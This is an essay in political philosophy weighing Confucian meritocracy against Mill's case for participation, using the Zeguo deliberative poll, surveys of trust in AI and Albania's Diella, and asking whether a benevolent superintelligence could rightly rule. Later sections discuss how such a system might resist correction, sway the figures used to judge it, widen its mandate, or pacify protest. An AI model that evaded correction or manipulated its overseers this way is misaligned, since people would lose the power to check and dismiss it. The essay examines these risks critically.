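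Even if people freely and honestly prefer rule by guardians, that would not show that they live well under it. Confucians judge a life partly by character and relationships, and these survey questions measured neither. Widespread contentment in China is therefore compatible with both Mill's theory and Chan's.

### A day of deliberation in Zeguo

Experiments with participation are more useful here, because researchers can see whether participants change. In 2005 Zeguo, a township in coastal Zhejiang province with about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants, was considering thirty building projects that would have cost 137 million yuan. The government could raise about 40 million. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how officials let a random sample of residents set the priorities through a deliberative poll. In this method,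 organizers ask people for their opinions, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then ask them again.

The organisers drew 275 names from the household register. On 9 April, 257 people came, each receiving about six US dollars, and 235 completed both questionnaires. More than 60 per cent were farmers, and only about a fifth had a high school education. They spent part of the day in sixteen small groups, led by schoolteachers trained to hide their own opinions. In full sessions, they questioned panels of competing experts.

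The participants' knowledge improved a little. Their average score on four questions about the township, such as how many parks it had, rose from 31 to 42 per cent, when guessing alone would have produced about 24 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues also rated each project by how much of the township it would benefit, and found that support tended to rise most for the projects with the widest benefits (a correlation of 0.66). On a scale from 0 to 1, support for sewage treatment rose from 0.83 to 0.92, while support for roads within particular villages fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

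Fishkin and colleagues connect this shift to Mill's idea that local institutions teach public spirit, and note that later scholars had struggled to find clear evidence for it. But self-interest could also explain the shift. Everybody benefits from better sewage treatment, so a farmer who learned what the plants would do had a selfish reason to support them. To separate concern for others from better-informed self-interest, researchers would need to see people support a project that helped only another village.

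The study also had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part, and some of the gain in knowledge may come from answering the same questions twice. Fishkin and colleagues report no measure of confidence and suggest only that such events could give people "a sense of empowerment" in the long run.

The participants do not seem to have followed their social superiors. On eight of ten groups of projects, the sample moved away from the position that business owners and merchants held at the start. In three of the six groups of projects where opinion changed most clearly, the people who ended the day knowing most had shifted significantly further than the others. This is some evidence against the *Analects*' picture of common people bending like grass in the wind, though the participants may have learned a good deal from the experts.

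Officials had promised to fund the projects that the sample rated highest. According to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, 84 of the 92 deputies in the local people's congress approved the list. The government built the top twelve projects and none of the others. The party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had expected more support for roads and for projects that improved the town's image, and less for the environment. His surprise supports Ziliotti's argument that leaders do not know what people want until they ask.

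For one day, these residents had something close to shared control, but officials had chosen the thirty projects and could have decided not to hold the poll. Baogang He, one of the organisers, had described this kind of control in his work with Mark Warren. ChinaFile's *China's Experiment with Deliberative Democracy* describes such consultations as a compromise that the party increasingly favours and that concedes nothing on universal suffrage. Jiang said he had given up some power over decisions but "we gain more power back", because people accepted the results. Fishkin and colleagues think such polls could prepare people for democracy or delay it by making the existing system more legitimate.

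Zeguo held further polls. In 2008 residents discussed the township's whole budget, and Study Times reports that 175 of the 197 people selected took part. One participant wanted to move five million yuan from a civic square to rural roads. A farmer who asks for rural roads may be thinking of the poorest villages or of his own. Most of the congress deputies watched the discussion and later adjusted the budget in response.

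Mill would like most of what happened in Zeguo. People with little schooling learned something and took a wider view of their township after one day on which their opinions had a practical effect. But they did so under a one-party government and without a vote for any national office, so Bai, who would give citizens full control of local affairs, could be equally pleased. Mill also cared about the effect on a whole people, and the 2005 poll had places for only about one permanent resident in four hundred.

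Chan could say that the participants benefited from having real responsibility within a group, and that a temple committee or a parents' association might have benefited them as much. Shin's work partly supports him, since Shin found that Confucian support for strong families goes with trust and tolerance in the wider society. If so, caring for relatives need not crowd out concern for strangers, as Bai also argues. But trusting strangers is easier than giving something up for them, and Mill wanted public duties to teach people to make such sacrifices.

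Nobody designed these surveys or polls to decide between Mill and Chan. A study that could do so would have to follow people for years, comparing those who share in public decisions with similar people who have equally serious duties in associations without public power, and with others who have neither role. It would also have to test how people in each group treat those they will never meet, instead of asking what government they prefer. Drawing names at random, as the organisers did in Zeguo, would help, because people who volunteer for public duties probably care more about the public to begin with.

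## The case for extending the argument to a superintelligent ruler

If people can live well under rulers they have no power to choose or dismiss, those rulers may not have to be human. A superintelligence is an AI system far more able than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that political theorists should already be working out what authority such a system could have, since the heads of the leading AI laboratories expect to build one within years. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on the technology in early 2026.

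No philosopher seems to have argued outright that Confucian meritocracy justifies rule by a superintelligence. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction. It combines premises that various Confucians hold with a premise about machines that none of them has defended.

Some writers come close to making this case. *Machine Ruling* (2015) proposes government by machines because human leaders decide emotionally, conceal information and apply the same policy differently to different groups. It cites a Chinese saying that nobody is perfect, but it does not draw on Confucian theories of merit or the good life. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) applies the idea of the sage-king to the Chinese state that directs AI, and an opinion piece in Asia Times (2025) argues that Confucian societies are the best prepared to steer a superintelligence. Both keep people in charge. Baldwin Wong,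 in *Confucian Digital Democracy*, accepts many of the meritocrats' complaints about existing democracies but would use digital technology to support a Confucian democracy.

### The argument in steps

1. Authority exists for the good of the governed, and it is legitimate when it serves them well and they willingly accept it. **(Chan. Bell and Bai also judge governments largely by how well they serve the people.)**
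2. Nobody has a natural right to rule, and that includes the people as a whole. **(Chan.)**
3. A good life consists of material security, moral self-cultivation and virtuous relationships. **(Chan's reading of the early Confucians.)**
4. People can have all of these without a share in control of the government. **(The flourishing claim. Chan thinks nobody has shown that moral growth requires politics. Bell and Bai need some version of the claim, though Bai would still give everyone a vote.)**
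5. The ablest and most virtuous candidates should govern. **(Bell, for the top leaders of a country like China. Bai, for one house of a national legislature.)**
6. A benevolent superintelligence would be abler than any human leader and at least as virtuous. **(None of the three. Its greater ability follows from the definition, and its virtue is an assumption.)**
7. If people would willingly accept a benevolent superintelligence, it should govern.

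The denial of a natural right to rule matters because people with such a right could object that the superintelligence was taking something that belonged to them. Rost finds a similar idea in the work of the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent, who thinks a state holds power as a trustee for its people. People need not have chosen the trustee, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to end the arrangement. The service conception of authority also does not specify what kind of being must provide the service. In Raz's version, as Rost explains it, people need not understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record.

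Chan accepts most of the premises but not the fifth, since he would not replace a competent government whenever someone better appears. A defender of the extension could reply that handing power to a superintelligence would mean one change instead of many, and that a superintelligence would surpass an adequate government by much more than one human politician surpasses another. Chan could still say that an adequate government is enough, in which case his premises would allow people to choose a superintelligent ruler but not oblige them to.

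Bai's reasoning extends more easily. He would limit the power of working people because they lack the time to study national affairs. Compared with a superintelligence, the members of his upper house would be in the same position, since none of them could read a whole national budget and check every figure in it. If better judgement entitles some people to more power than others, Bai needs a reason why it would not entitle a superintelligence to more power still. He might find one in compassion, which he thinks first grows within a family.

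Bell offers a different limit. He thinks elections may suit small countries because those countries' mistakes do less harm elsewhere, so his case for meritocracy is strongest for problems that cross borders. A defender could therefore propose giving a superintelligence authority over a few such problems and leaving everything else to existing governments. Rost examines this kind of arrangement under the name "bounded" authority. The principle of subsidiarity gives each decision to the lowest level of government able to handle it, and Rost notes that it supports moving problems to a higher level when existing institutions can't solve them. Overall, though, Rost judges the arrangement unfavourably.

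### Familiar objections that lose some force

Human meritocracies struggle to find virtuous leaders, whether by examination or by colleagues' recommendations. Qin Zhu, who writes on Confucian ethics and technocracy (government by technical experts), says that technocrats can be chosen for their virtue, or engineers can build virtue into the systems they design. If engineers could do that with a superintelligence, they could also test it on thousands of invented cases before giving it any power, whereas a minister's colleagues see only how he handled the temptations he happened to meet. The tests would help only if the people running them could recognise good government and the system behaved the same way in office.

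Corrupt officials often steal for their families or repay friends. A superintelligence would have no family to enrich and no father to protect, but the people who owned or maintained it would still have families and friends they might favor.

Imperial China never worked out how to choose an emperor by merit, and because the throne was hereditary, an able ruler might be succeeded by a foolish son. A superintelligence would not grow old, and if engineers built a better one, they could compare both systems on the same problems before replacing the old one. Nobody would have to spend decades training for the top posts, which would remove Bell's main reason for a single ruling party.

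Ziliotti's argument that no small group of leaders knows enough is a more serious challenge to human meritocracy, but a more capable ruler could overcome part of it. The Zeguo poll reached only a small sample of residents, whereas a superintelligence could talk to all of them, including migrants, and remember what each one said. Rost cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, who thought no group of guardians could in practice have the knowledge and virtue their role demands. Rost suggests that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge. Landemore's case for the wisdom of the many is harder to apply to a superintelligence, because she compares groups of people with individual people, and nobody has tested whether her conclusion holds for a very different kind of mind.

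Ziliotti also thinks that leaders who keep the final say may stop listening. More knowledge does not help with this, because these leaders no longer want to know. A defender of superintelligent rule has to rely on the ruler's benevolence, which the argument assumes.

People might even find a superintelligent ruler less insulting than the human elite that worried Michael Young. Losing an examination to a former classmate can hurt for years, but few people feel humiliated that a car is faster than they are.

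### Why greater ability does not answer Mill

Mill had already imagined a despot with superhuman powers, and he concluded that the people would still grow weaker. A superintelligence would remove difficulties that Mill raised and then set aside, such as the shortage of hours in the day and of officials fit to supervise the others. It may also weaken his separate argument that rulers overlook the interests of people who have no power. A system that had talked at length with thousands of strikers could put their case better than most members of Parliament in Mill's day.

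His main argument still stands, because it concerns what happens to people when somebody else makes every decision about their common affairs, however good those decisions are. To answer him, a defender needs to claim that people can live well without a share in control. The best support for that claim is Chan's view that people grow by carrying real responsibilities in a common life, which supports it equally well whether the ruler is a superintelligence or a committee.

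Greater ability could still help indirectly. A superintelligence that accepted Mill's psychology might leave schools, workplaces and town budgets to the people they affect, even where it could manage them better, much as a good teacher lets a pupil struggle with a sum. Mill expected the majority eventually to oppose even a despot who left local affairs to local people. But a superintelligence might explain itself and find compromises well enough to prevent a lasting quarrel, provided it persuaded people honestly.

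### Whether people would accept it

Chan makes willing acceptance part of legitimate authority, so the argument works only if people sincerely accept a superintelligent ruler. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, regularly surveys people in many countries about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent already trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Four of that year's surveys had between 986 and 1,065 participants each. In the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots for trust. People trusted the chatbots more than the companies that make them.

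The Collective Intelligence Project is inconsistent about what the 58 per cent measures. Its *Democracy and AI* gives it as the share of participants who think AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives. But Agnew, the organisation's research director, says about 37 per cent think AI could decide better than their government, and a later survey found almost the same. Probably the 58 per cent measures trust, and a little over a third of participants expect better decisions from AI.

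Even the higher figure is little evidence that people want AI to rule, because it compares AI with politicians, whom people tend to distrust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,594 people, found that the average answer to two statements about trusting the government was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet 49 per cent of participants wanted their government to use less AI, and 19 per cent wanted it to use more.

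In the later survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4 per cent chose a person who does. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. When asked about a case in which AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should still never set the rules everyone lives under. These people granted much of the premise about ability and still rejected the conclusion. The respondents were young and urban and had reliable internet access, so they are probably friendlier to AI than most people.

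Answers were much more favourable in a poll that first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with how well officials and politicians do their jobs, which may have raised support. In November 2025 Rasmussen Reports (2025), working with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy. Forty-one per cent were in favour, 49 per cent were against and the rest were not sure.

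Support also depends on how much power the AI would get. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people regarded decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate but were more willing to accept AI that supported human officials. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60 per cent approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. An actual "AI Mayor" candidacy in 2022 received only 516 votes.

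An older survey is the most useful for comparing China with the West. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an AI. According to NBC Washington, 51 per cent of Europeans and some 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. This fits the Asian Barometer's finding that many people in China put attentive government ahead of democratic procedure. But the survey averaged only about 250 people per country, and Chinese voters do not choose their national legislators directly, so they would give up less than voters who do.

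Nobody in these surveys had lived under a superintelligence, and most were probably thinking of a chatbot. They might change their minds after twenty years of excellent government, but their acceptance would be hard to interpret, as contentment in China is, because the ruler would have had those years to shape their opinions.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania is the best-known example of a government giving an AI a minister's title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as minister for artificial intelligence and, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". A week later the government showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after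 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote.

Diella had almost no power. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree did not list Diella among them. Instead, it made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Diella began as an assistant on the government's public services website, and an information technology expert told DW that it was still "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the same expert saw no public evidence of a change four months later. By then the actor whose face and voice the avatar used was suing for a million euros, saying she had agreed only to the website assistant.

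The promise about tenders also ran into trouble in December 2025, when an Albanian court put senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest and other restrictions while prosecutors investigated suspected irregularities in public tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on when Diella's first year ended. The allegations concern the officials and not any decision by Diella, but they show that an incorruptible machine would guarantee little if the people around it could be bribed.

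Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned the virtual minister, Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), they said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. The judges regarded it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

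Rama won the case because the court found that Diella was not really a minister. Albanians have therefore not yet had the chance to accept or refuse government by AI, and the episode mainly shows that a government can claim the authority of an impartial machine while a politician keeps control of it. Diella was still appearing in that role in November 2026, presenting a reform of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026).

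## The case against extending the argument to a superintelligent ruler

The flourishing claim implies that people could live good lives under an AI far more capable than Diella if it governed well. That would answer Mill's main objection to a good despot, but it would not give the AI a right to rule. A child can thrive with foster parents, but that gives no couple a right to a child. People could presumably also live well under a good king or a good council drawn by lot, so the flourishing claim gives no reason to prefer a superintelligence to either.

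The ruler's right to rule has to come from another step in the extended argument, mainly the one that gives power to the ablest and most virtuous. The philosopher David Estlund calls the move from superior knowledge to a right to command the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that does not give her the right to run his kitchen. Rost (2026) applies the phrase to rule by AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the current version of the paper on bounded superintelligent authority.

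*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) adds a reason specific to government. An AI may detect more errors than people do, but someone still has to decide which ones to correct. A system might notice before any official does that village pupils are falling behind and that the buses lose money, but this does not settle which problem deserves the funding. A system's training also influences which problems it notices.

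A Confucian has a better answer to the argument for a superintelligent ruler than most people who want experts to rule. On the service conception, people have a reason to obey a government that serves them well, so a ruler's knowledge can lead to authority if it produces good results. Rost considers this the strongest case for government by AI and thinks nobody should dismiss it. But Chan thinks an adequate government keeps its right to rule even when a better candidate appears, and he also requires the people's willing acceptance. For a Confucian like him, a superintelligence could rule rightly only if it left people the kind of life he describes and they could sincerely accept its rule.

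### Machines as servants

Bell rejects rule by machines for a different reason. In the fifth chapter of *Just Hierarchy* (2020), he and the philosopher Wang Pei argue that machines should always serve people because machines have no consciousness or feelings. The book defends several unequal relationships, such as the one between parents and children, and compares the proper relationship between people and machines to that between master and slave. In a comment on Angle's *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Bell agrees that the metaphor is inexact and suggests that "master-servant" might have been better.

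Bell and Wang's chapter draws substantially on Marx. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu 2023) explains that they hope for "higher communism", a society in which machines meet everyone's material needs and people are free to develop as they see fit. In their account, capitalists help bring it about because competition forces them to keep improving their machines. Bell and Wang expect AI to cause ethical dilemmas but no catastrophe in the short to medium term. In the long term, they fear that superintelligent machines could enslave people, and they want "a strong and capable pro-human organization" to keep humans in control.

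A machine's lack of consciousness is a good reason to think that people may use it as a tool, since it has no feelings to hurt, but it is a weak reason for refusing to let it govern. People obey written constitutions, which have no feelings either. A supporter of superintelligent rule could even count the lack of feeling as an advantage, because a ruler that wants nothing for itself cannot be greedy. Adding that machines should serve people does not strengthen the objection, because on the service conception rulers should serve people too.

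Bell and Wang's stronger reason is their fear of losing control. Bell told the Center on National Security (2020) that the political community must ensure that machines serve human needs "rather than the other way around". This danger does not arise in the extended argument, where the ruler is benevolent by assumption. People deciding whether to build such a ruler could not assume this, so the fear is a good argument against building one. But it does not show that a superintelligence known to be benevolent would lack the right to rule.

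### The hope placed in the Chinese Communist Party

Bell and Wang would prefer an enforceable international agreement on the limits of AI research. They doubt that countries will reach one, and suggest the Chinese Communist Party as the second-best protector of human control. They argue that technology companies exist to make a profit and will resist regulation, while the party is at least supposed to serve the people. They end the book by telling readers that "we need to pray for the victory of the CCP".

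In *Daniel A Bell replies*, a letter to the Asian Review of Books, Bell argues that this passage does not excuse the party. He writes that the party could lead the struggle against dangerous AI "if and only if" it is seriously committed to Marxist ideals, and that it should also hold Confucian values. He thinks its early success in containing COVID-19 gives some support to the view that controlling dangerous science may require a strong government. The reviewer, Peter Gordon, replies that the book's closing words risk alienating the readers Bell hopes to persuade.

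*The Neo-Confucian Bluff* (2020), a review in *First Things* by the literary scholar David Lyle Jeffrey, is harsher. Jeffrey objects that on this view the people most fit to govern turn out to be those with the most power. He points to the arrest of Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua University professor who had criticised the government.

Bell's condition answers part of this objection, since he does not say that power makes the party fit to lead. But outsiders cannot enforce the condition, and Bell told Angle that the gap between the ideal of meritocracy and the reality in China had been growing for several years. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents able to enforce the law could give unprecedented power to whoever controls them, including companies that want to protect their business and authoritarian governments that want to silence dissent. A party with such agents would be harder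 to hold to its principles. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* describes how China's technology policy turned after 2012 from market-oriented modernisation towards "comprehensive" securitisation, in which the state treats technology as a matter of security.

Bell and Wang are right to worry about a company that controls a superintelligence and answers to no government. But that worry supports the party no better than it supports the international agreement they rank first.

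### Driving and teaching

Bell returned to the subject in April 2026 in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, where he judges AI by whether it leaves people more time for humane relationships and creative work. He thinks Confucians should welcome self-driving cars, because families can talk while the car drives, and robot carers that let old people spend more time with those they love, though he suggests making the robots ugly so that nobody becomes attached to them.

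Bell treats teaching differently. A good Confucian teacher wins a student's trust, sets an example, and eats, drinks and sings with students after class. Bell thinks an AI cannot replace such a teacher and is acceptable only where no human teacher is available.

The essay does not discuss AI officials, but its examples of driving and teaching can be applied to them. If governing is like driving, a necessary chore for most people, they should be glad to hand it over and spend the time with their families. If it is more like teaching, they lose something by handing it over, even when the machine does it well. The flourishing claim gives some support to the comparison with driving, because it implies that most people can do without politics. But the early Confucians thought rulers should improve their people by example and ritual, which makes ruling more like good teaching as Bell describes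 it.

### If machines were conscious

Bell and Wang's reason for keeping machines as servants would fail if machines became conscious, and people might not know when that had happened. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that philosophers do not know how to test for consciousness and disagree about whether a being needs it to have moral status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could be a person without having any feelings. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they take a person to be anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They think that no present system has these capacities and that future systems will not acquire them by accident, but that developers may soon be able to design systems that have them.

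People could seriously wrong a conscious machine, or an artificial person, by enslaving it, but it would not therefore have a right to rule them. In Rawls's theory a person is a full and equal member of society, and equals do not command one another by right. Chan's denial that anyone has a natural right to rule would also apply to the machine.

Confucian meritocrats want offices to go to the able and virtuous whatever their birth, and Bell and Wang reject hierarchies based on race or sex. If a machine were conscious and had the qualities they look for in a leader, they would still need a reason other than its origin to keep it out of office.

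Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest where to look for such a reason. They think artificial persons would differ from human ones in what makes them the same person over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they cooperate, so the two kinds of person should not have identical rights. For example, an official that could copy itself might hold every office at once. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai also show that people can stop regarding AI as a tool without giving up control of it. They criticise the view of AI as a mere instrument and propose ethical contracts between humans and machines, but when the two sides conflict, they want the system to suspend the matter and leave the decision to human deliberation.

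If a machine might be conscious and virtuous as well as capable, the case against letting it rule has to depend on what humans would lose.

### Office closed to everyone

One loss is the chance to govern. Baldwin Wong explains in *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule* that Confucian meritocrats would give an elite more power only if everyone had an equal opportunity for education and selection. A farmer's daughter could in principle join the party and rise to the top under Bell's system, but not under a superintelligence, however gifted she was.

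A meritocrat can reply that equal opportunity matters because it helps a country find its best leaders. If no human being could govern as well as the machine, keeping the top posts open would no longer serve that purpose. Closing them to everyone would not single anyone out for insult, and hardly anyone would lose more than a remote chance of office.

In imperial China, far more men studied in the hope of office than ever held a post, and many who failed the examinations became teachers or doctors. If nobody could hope to govern, fewer people would study how government works. Their own lives might be no worse for it, but a country needs some people who can tell whether a superintelligent ruler still governs well and who could take over if it failed.

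A superintelligence could train human deputies to take over from it, as airlines train pilots to land without the autopilot. But pilots land real planes, and deputies who had never made a decision that counted would probably be poor replacements.

### Responsibilities that the ruler might take over

Chan's reply to Mill depends on people having real responsibilities outside politics. A human government that holds no elections usually leaves much of work, schooling and community life to other people, if only because it cannot do everything itself, but a superintelligence might be able to run all of it.

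In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier asks what people will do all day if AI surpasses them at every kind of economically necessary work, and reports an emerging consensus that the answer is relationships. Some jobs might survive in what the economist Alex Imas calls "the relational sector", where customers want a human being. This future should appeal to Confucians, who count good relationships as part of a good life.

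Confucian relationships, however, consist largely of duties. A son who no longer has to earn money for his parents, drive them to the doctor or nurse them can still visit and listen to them, perhaps more patiently. But he will have fewer occasions to put their needs before his own, and the early Confucians thought people learned to care about others largely through such duties. Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, raises a similar concern about chatbots marketed with the promise that nobody need ever be alone. The *Great Learning* tells the exemplary person to be watchful when alone, because only he can then see whether his goodness is sincere. Wang thinks that constantly available companions remove this solitude, which real friendship depends on.

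The best reply is that a benevolent ruler would accept Chan's argument and confine itself to a few tasks. Rost describes three ways in which such a limit could erode. Legislatures that see the system succeed at one task may vote to give it others. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it may act beyond its mandate, and people grateful for the result may approve afterwards. Subjects also overlap, so a system responsible for climate policy will find reasons to intervene in farming and transport. Each transfer could be sensible and democratic, yet together they could leave people with little to do. Rost thinks better institutions might prevent this, such as independent bodies that enforce the mandate's limits.

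Even a perfectly benevolent ruler would face a further difficulty, because people have real responsibility only if something can go wrong. A junior surgeon still has some responsibility when a senior surgeon is standing by, because the senior surgeon cannot foresee every slip. But a superintelligence might foresee that a clinic run by volunteers would fail to recognise a child's illness next month. It would then have to step in or let the child suffer for the sake of the volunteers' characters. If it stepped in every time, the volunteers would have no real responsibility for the clinic.

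Perhaps a superintelligent ruler could allow small failures and prevent serious ones, as sensible parents do. People could keep a good deal of responsibility that way, but they would live within limits set by somebody else, as children do, for their entire lives.

### Judging and refusing the ruler

Chan also requires that the people willingly accept their ruler, but we can learn little from their acceptance of a ruler they can neither judge nor refuse. Rost examines whether people could judge or refuse a superintelligence, using a deliberately mild case. The system has one limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties, and national and local governments keep all other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job.

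Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements, after first trying each one on an existing human institution. Corrigibility means that people can correct the system or shut it down. Non-domination is the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligence | What a solution would need |
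|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Software that predicts reoffending, used in criminal sentencing | Citizens may be unable to follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot assess its performance | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist correction | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission | It can interfere at will, even if it never does | New political theory |
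| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' warnings about EU laws | Its mandate tends to grow | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

A Confucian need not accept every row. The problem of legitimacy comes largely from Rawls, who thought citizens must be able to assess the reasons for using political power. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which engineers might learn to reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even if it were visible. Chan does not seem to require that people follow a ruler's reasoning, and patients can sincerely trust a surgeon whose methods they do not understand.

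Patients can, however, find out whether the surgeon's operations succeed, and Raz's version of the service conception requires that people be able to judge an authority's record in the same way. Legislators and their economists can judge a central bank by whether prices are stable, question its governors and eventually replace them. With a superintelligence, people would struggle to work out what would have happened without it. It could also foresee how they would judge it and influence the figures they used. If the results of a happiness survey kept improving, people would need to know whether the survey still measured happiness, and perhaps only the system could tell them.

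Human institutions usually have several safeguards that work separately. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can change its mandate. Rost thinks these safeguards would weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system for themselves.

Refusing a superintelligent ruler would be just as hard. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people normally grant authority conditionally, but that their authorisation becomes unconditional if nobody is qualified to resist a judgement they regard as superintelligent. This blind deference also damages their self-respect. Chen (2021), reviewing *Just Hierarchy*, asks whether the well-being of China's weaker neighbours should depend on China's goodwill. Citizens would depend far more completely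 on the goodwill of a superintelligent ruler. Mencius could defend the lords who overthrew tyrants, but a lord's army would be of little use against a superintelligence.

Baldwin Wong expects people in a Confucian meritocracy to alternate between apathy and anger, because they disagree about what good government is and have few ways to change the government. In a democracy, protesters who have won some sympathy can go home and wait for the next election. Under a superintelligence that could calm or contain every protest, people might settle into apathy, which an observer could easily mistake for acceptance.

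The best reply is that people can judge many of a ruler's results without understanding how the ruler achieves them. They know whether they are hungry, whether the streets are safe and whether their children can read. Rost suggests limiting any such system to matters where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another. Rost also thinks that a very capable system might choose to accept correction, because keeping people's trust would help it govern. Cincinnatus is a human precedent. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC for up to six months in a military emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and still knew how to govern without him.

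If people kept a real power to judge and dismiss a superintelligence, they would share control of their government, and their ruler would be closer to the skilled officials Mill wanted than to his despot. If they did not keep that power, nobody could be confident that they willingly accepted their ruler. So the extended argument can securely meet Chan's condition only by giving people a share in power. They might still not need that share to live well, but they would need it for the ruler to be legitimate.

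A defender of superintelligent rule could offer a referendum every fifty years, as Bell does for his own system. Voters who rejected Bell's leaders could replace them with other people experienced in governing. After fifty years of superintelligent rule, there might be no such people left.

### The ruler as a moral example

Bell thinks a machine cannot replace a teacher who sets an example, and the early Confucians expected rulers to set one too. A superintelligence could show people what good policy looks like, but it could not show them what a person can become. Yu's years away from home fighting the flood impressed people because he had a family he wanted to see, whereas a machine without feelings could work on flood defences day and night without giving anything up. Mencius's assurance that anyone could become a Yao was encouraging because Yao was a human being.

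The objection has less force than it first seems. Yao and Shun, if they existed at all, had been dead for many centuries when Mencius held them up as models, so people can learn from someone they have no living relationship with. People under a superintelligent ruler would also still have parents, teachers and neighbours to learn from. Most citizens today know their national leaders only from a screen, and few try to live like them.

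People may also respond to machines more personally than Bell would like. Zhu gives the example of robots used to treat autistic children. These robots often need to seem human to be effective, so a child may think one has a mind of its own. Zhu also warns that parents may come to think the robot knows best and pay less attention to their child's treatment. Citizens who admired a superintelligent ruler might likewise assume it knows best and stop checking its work.

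How much the objection matters depends on why a Confucian wants virtuous rulers. If virtue only keeps officials from stealing or abusing their power, a machine that did neither would be good enough. Bell wants more than honesty from leaders, since he hopes to improve social relations as well as policy. He can therefore consistently prefer a human government that makes more mistakes than a machine would, but then his case for meritocracy does not depend only on how well the country is run.

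### A town decides whether to close a school

Imagine a town of 8,000 people with two primary schools. The smaller one has a leaking roof and 45 pupils, most from the poorer side of the river. The town could pay for a nurse at the old people's home by closing it. The decision would affect residents differently under each of four kinds of government.

Under an elected council, parents collect figures on bus journeys and repair costs. At a public meeting, a pensioner with no grandchildren hears how early the youngest pupils would have to leave home, and the parents hear what happens at night in a home without a nurse. Councillors who vote for closure meet the parents in the shops the next day and may lose their seats in the spring. Many residents will take no part, but they are free to, and a new council can reopen the school.

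Officials who consult the public could hold the same meeting, and residents might learn as much as the people of Zeguo learned from their day of discussion. They would practise finding things out, listening and persuading. But an official makes the decision, so a mother can ask for both the school and the nurse without having to say which matters more. If the official ignores her, she can petition his superiors or embarrass him, but she cannot vote him out.

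A superintelligence that decided only national policy would leave the school to the elected council, and residents would formally keep all their powers. This is close to Bai's arrangement for local affairs. In practice, the council would probably ask the system for a forecast. If the system predicted that the 45 pupils would learn more at the larger school, a councillor would need some courage to vote to keep the local one open.

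Rost describes how American courts handled a much weaker system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations, so it could inform a sentence but not decide it. A judge who knows the defendant's case can disagree with a simple statistical program, but a councillor would have much less confidence in disagreeing with a superintelligence. After several good forecasts, the council might reasonably vote to let the system plan all the town's schools.

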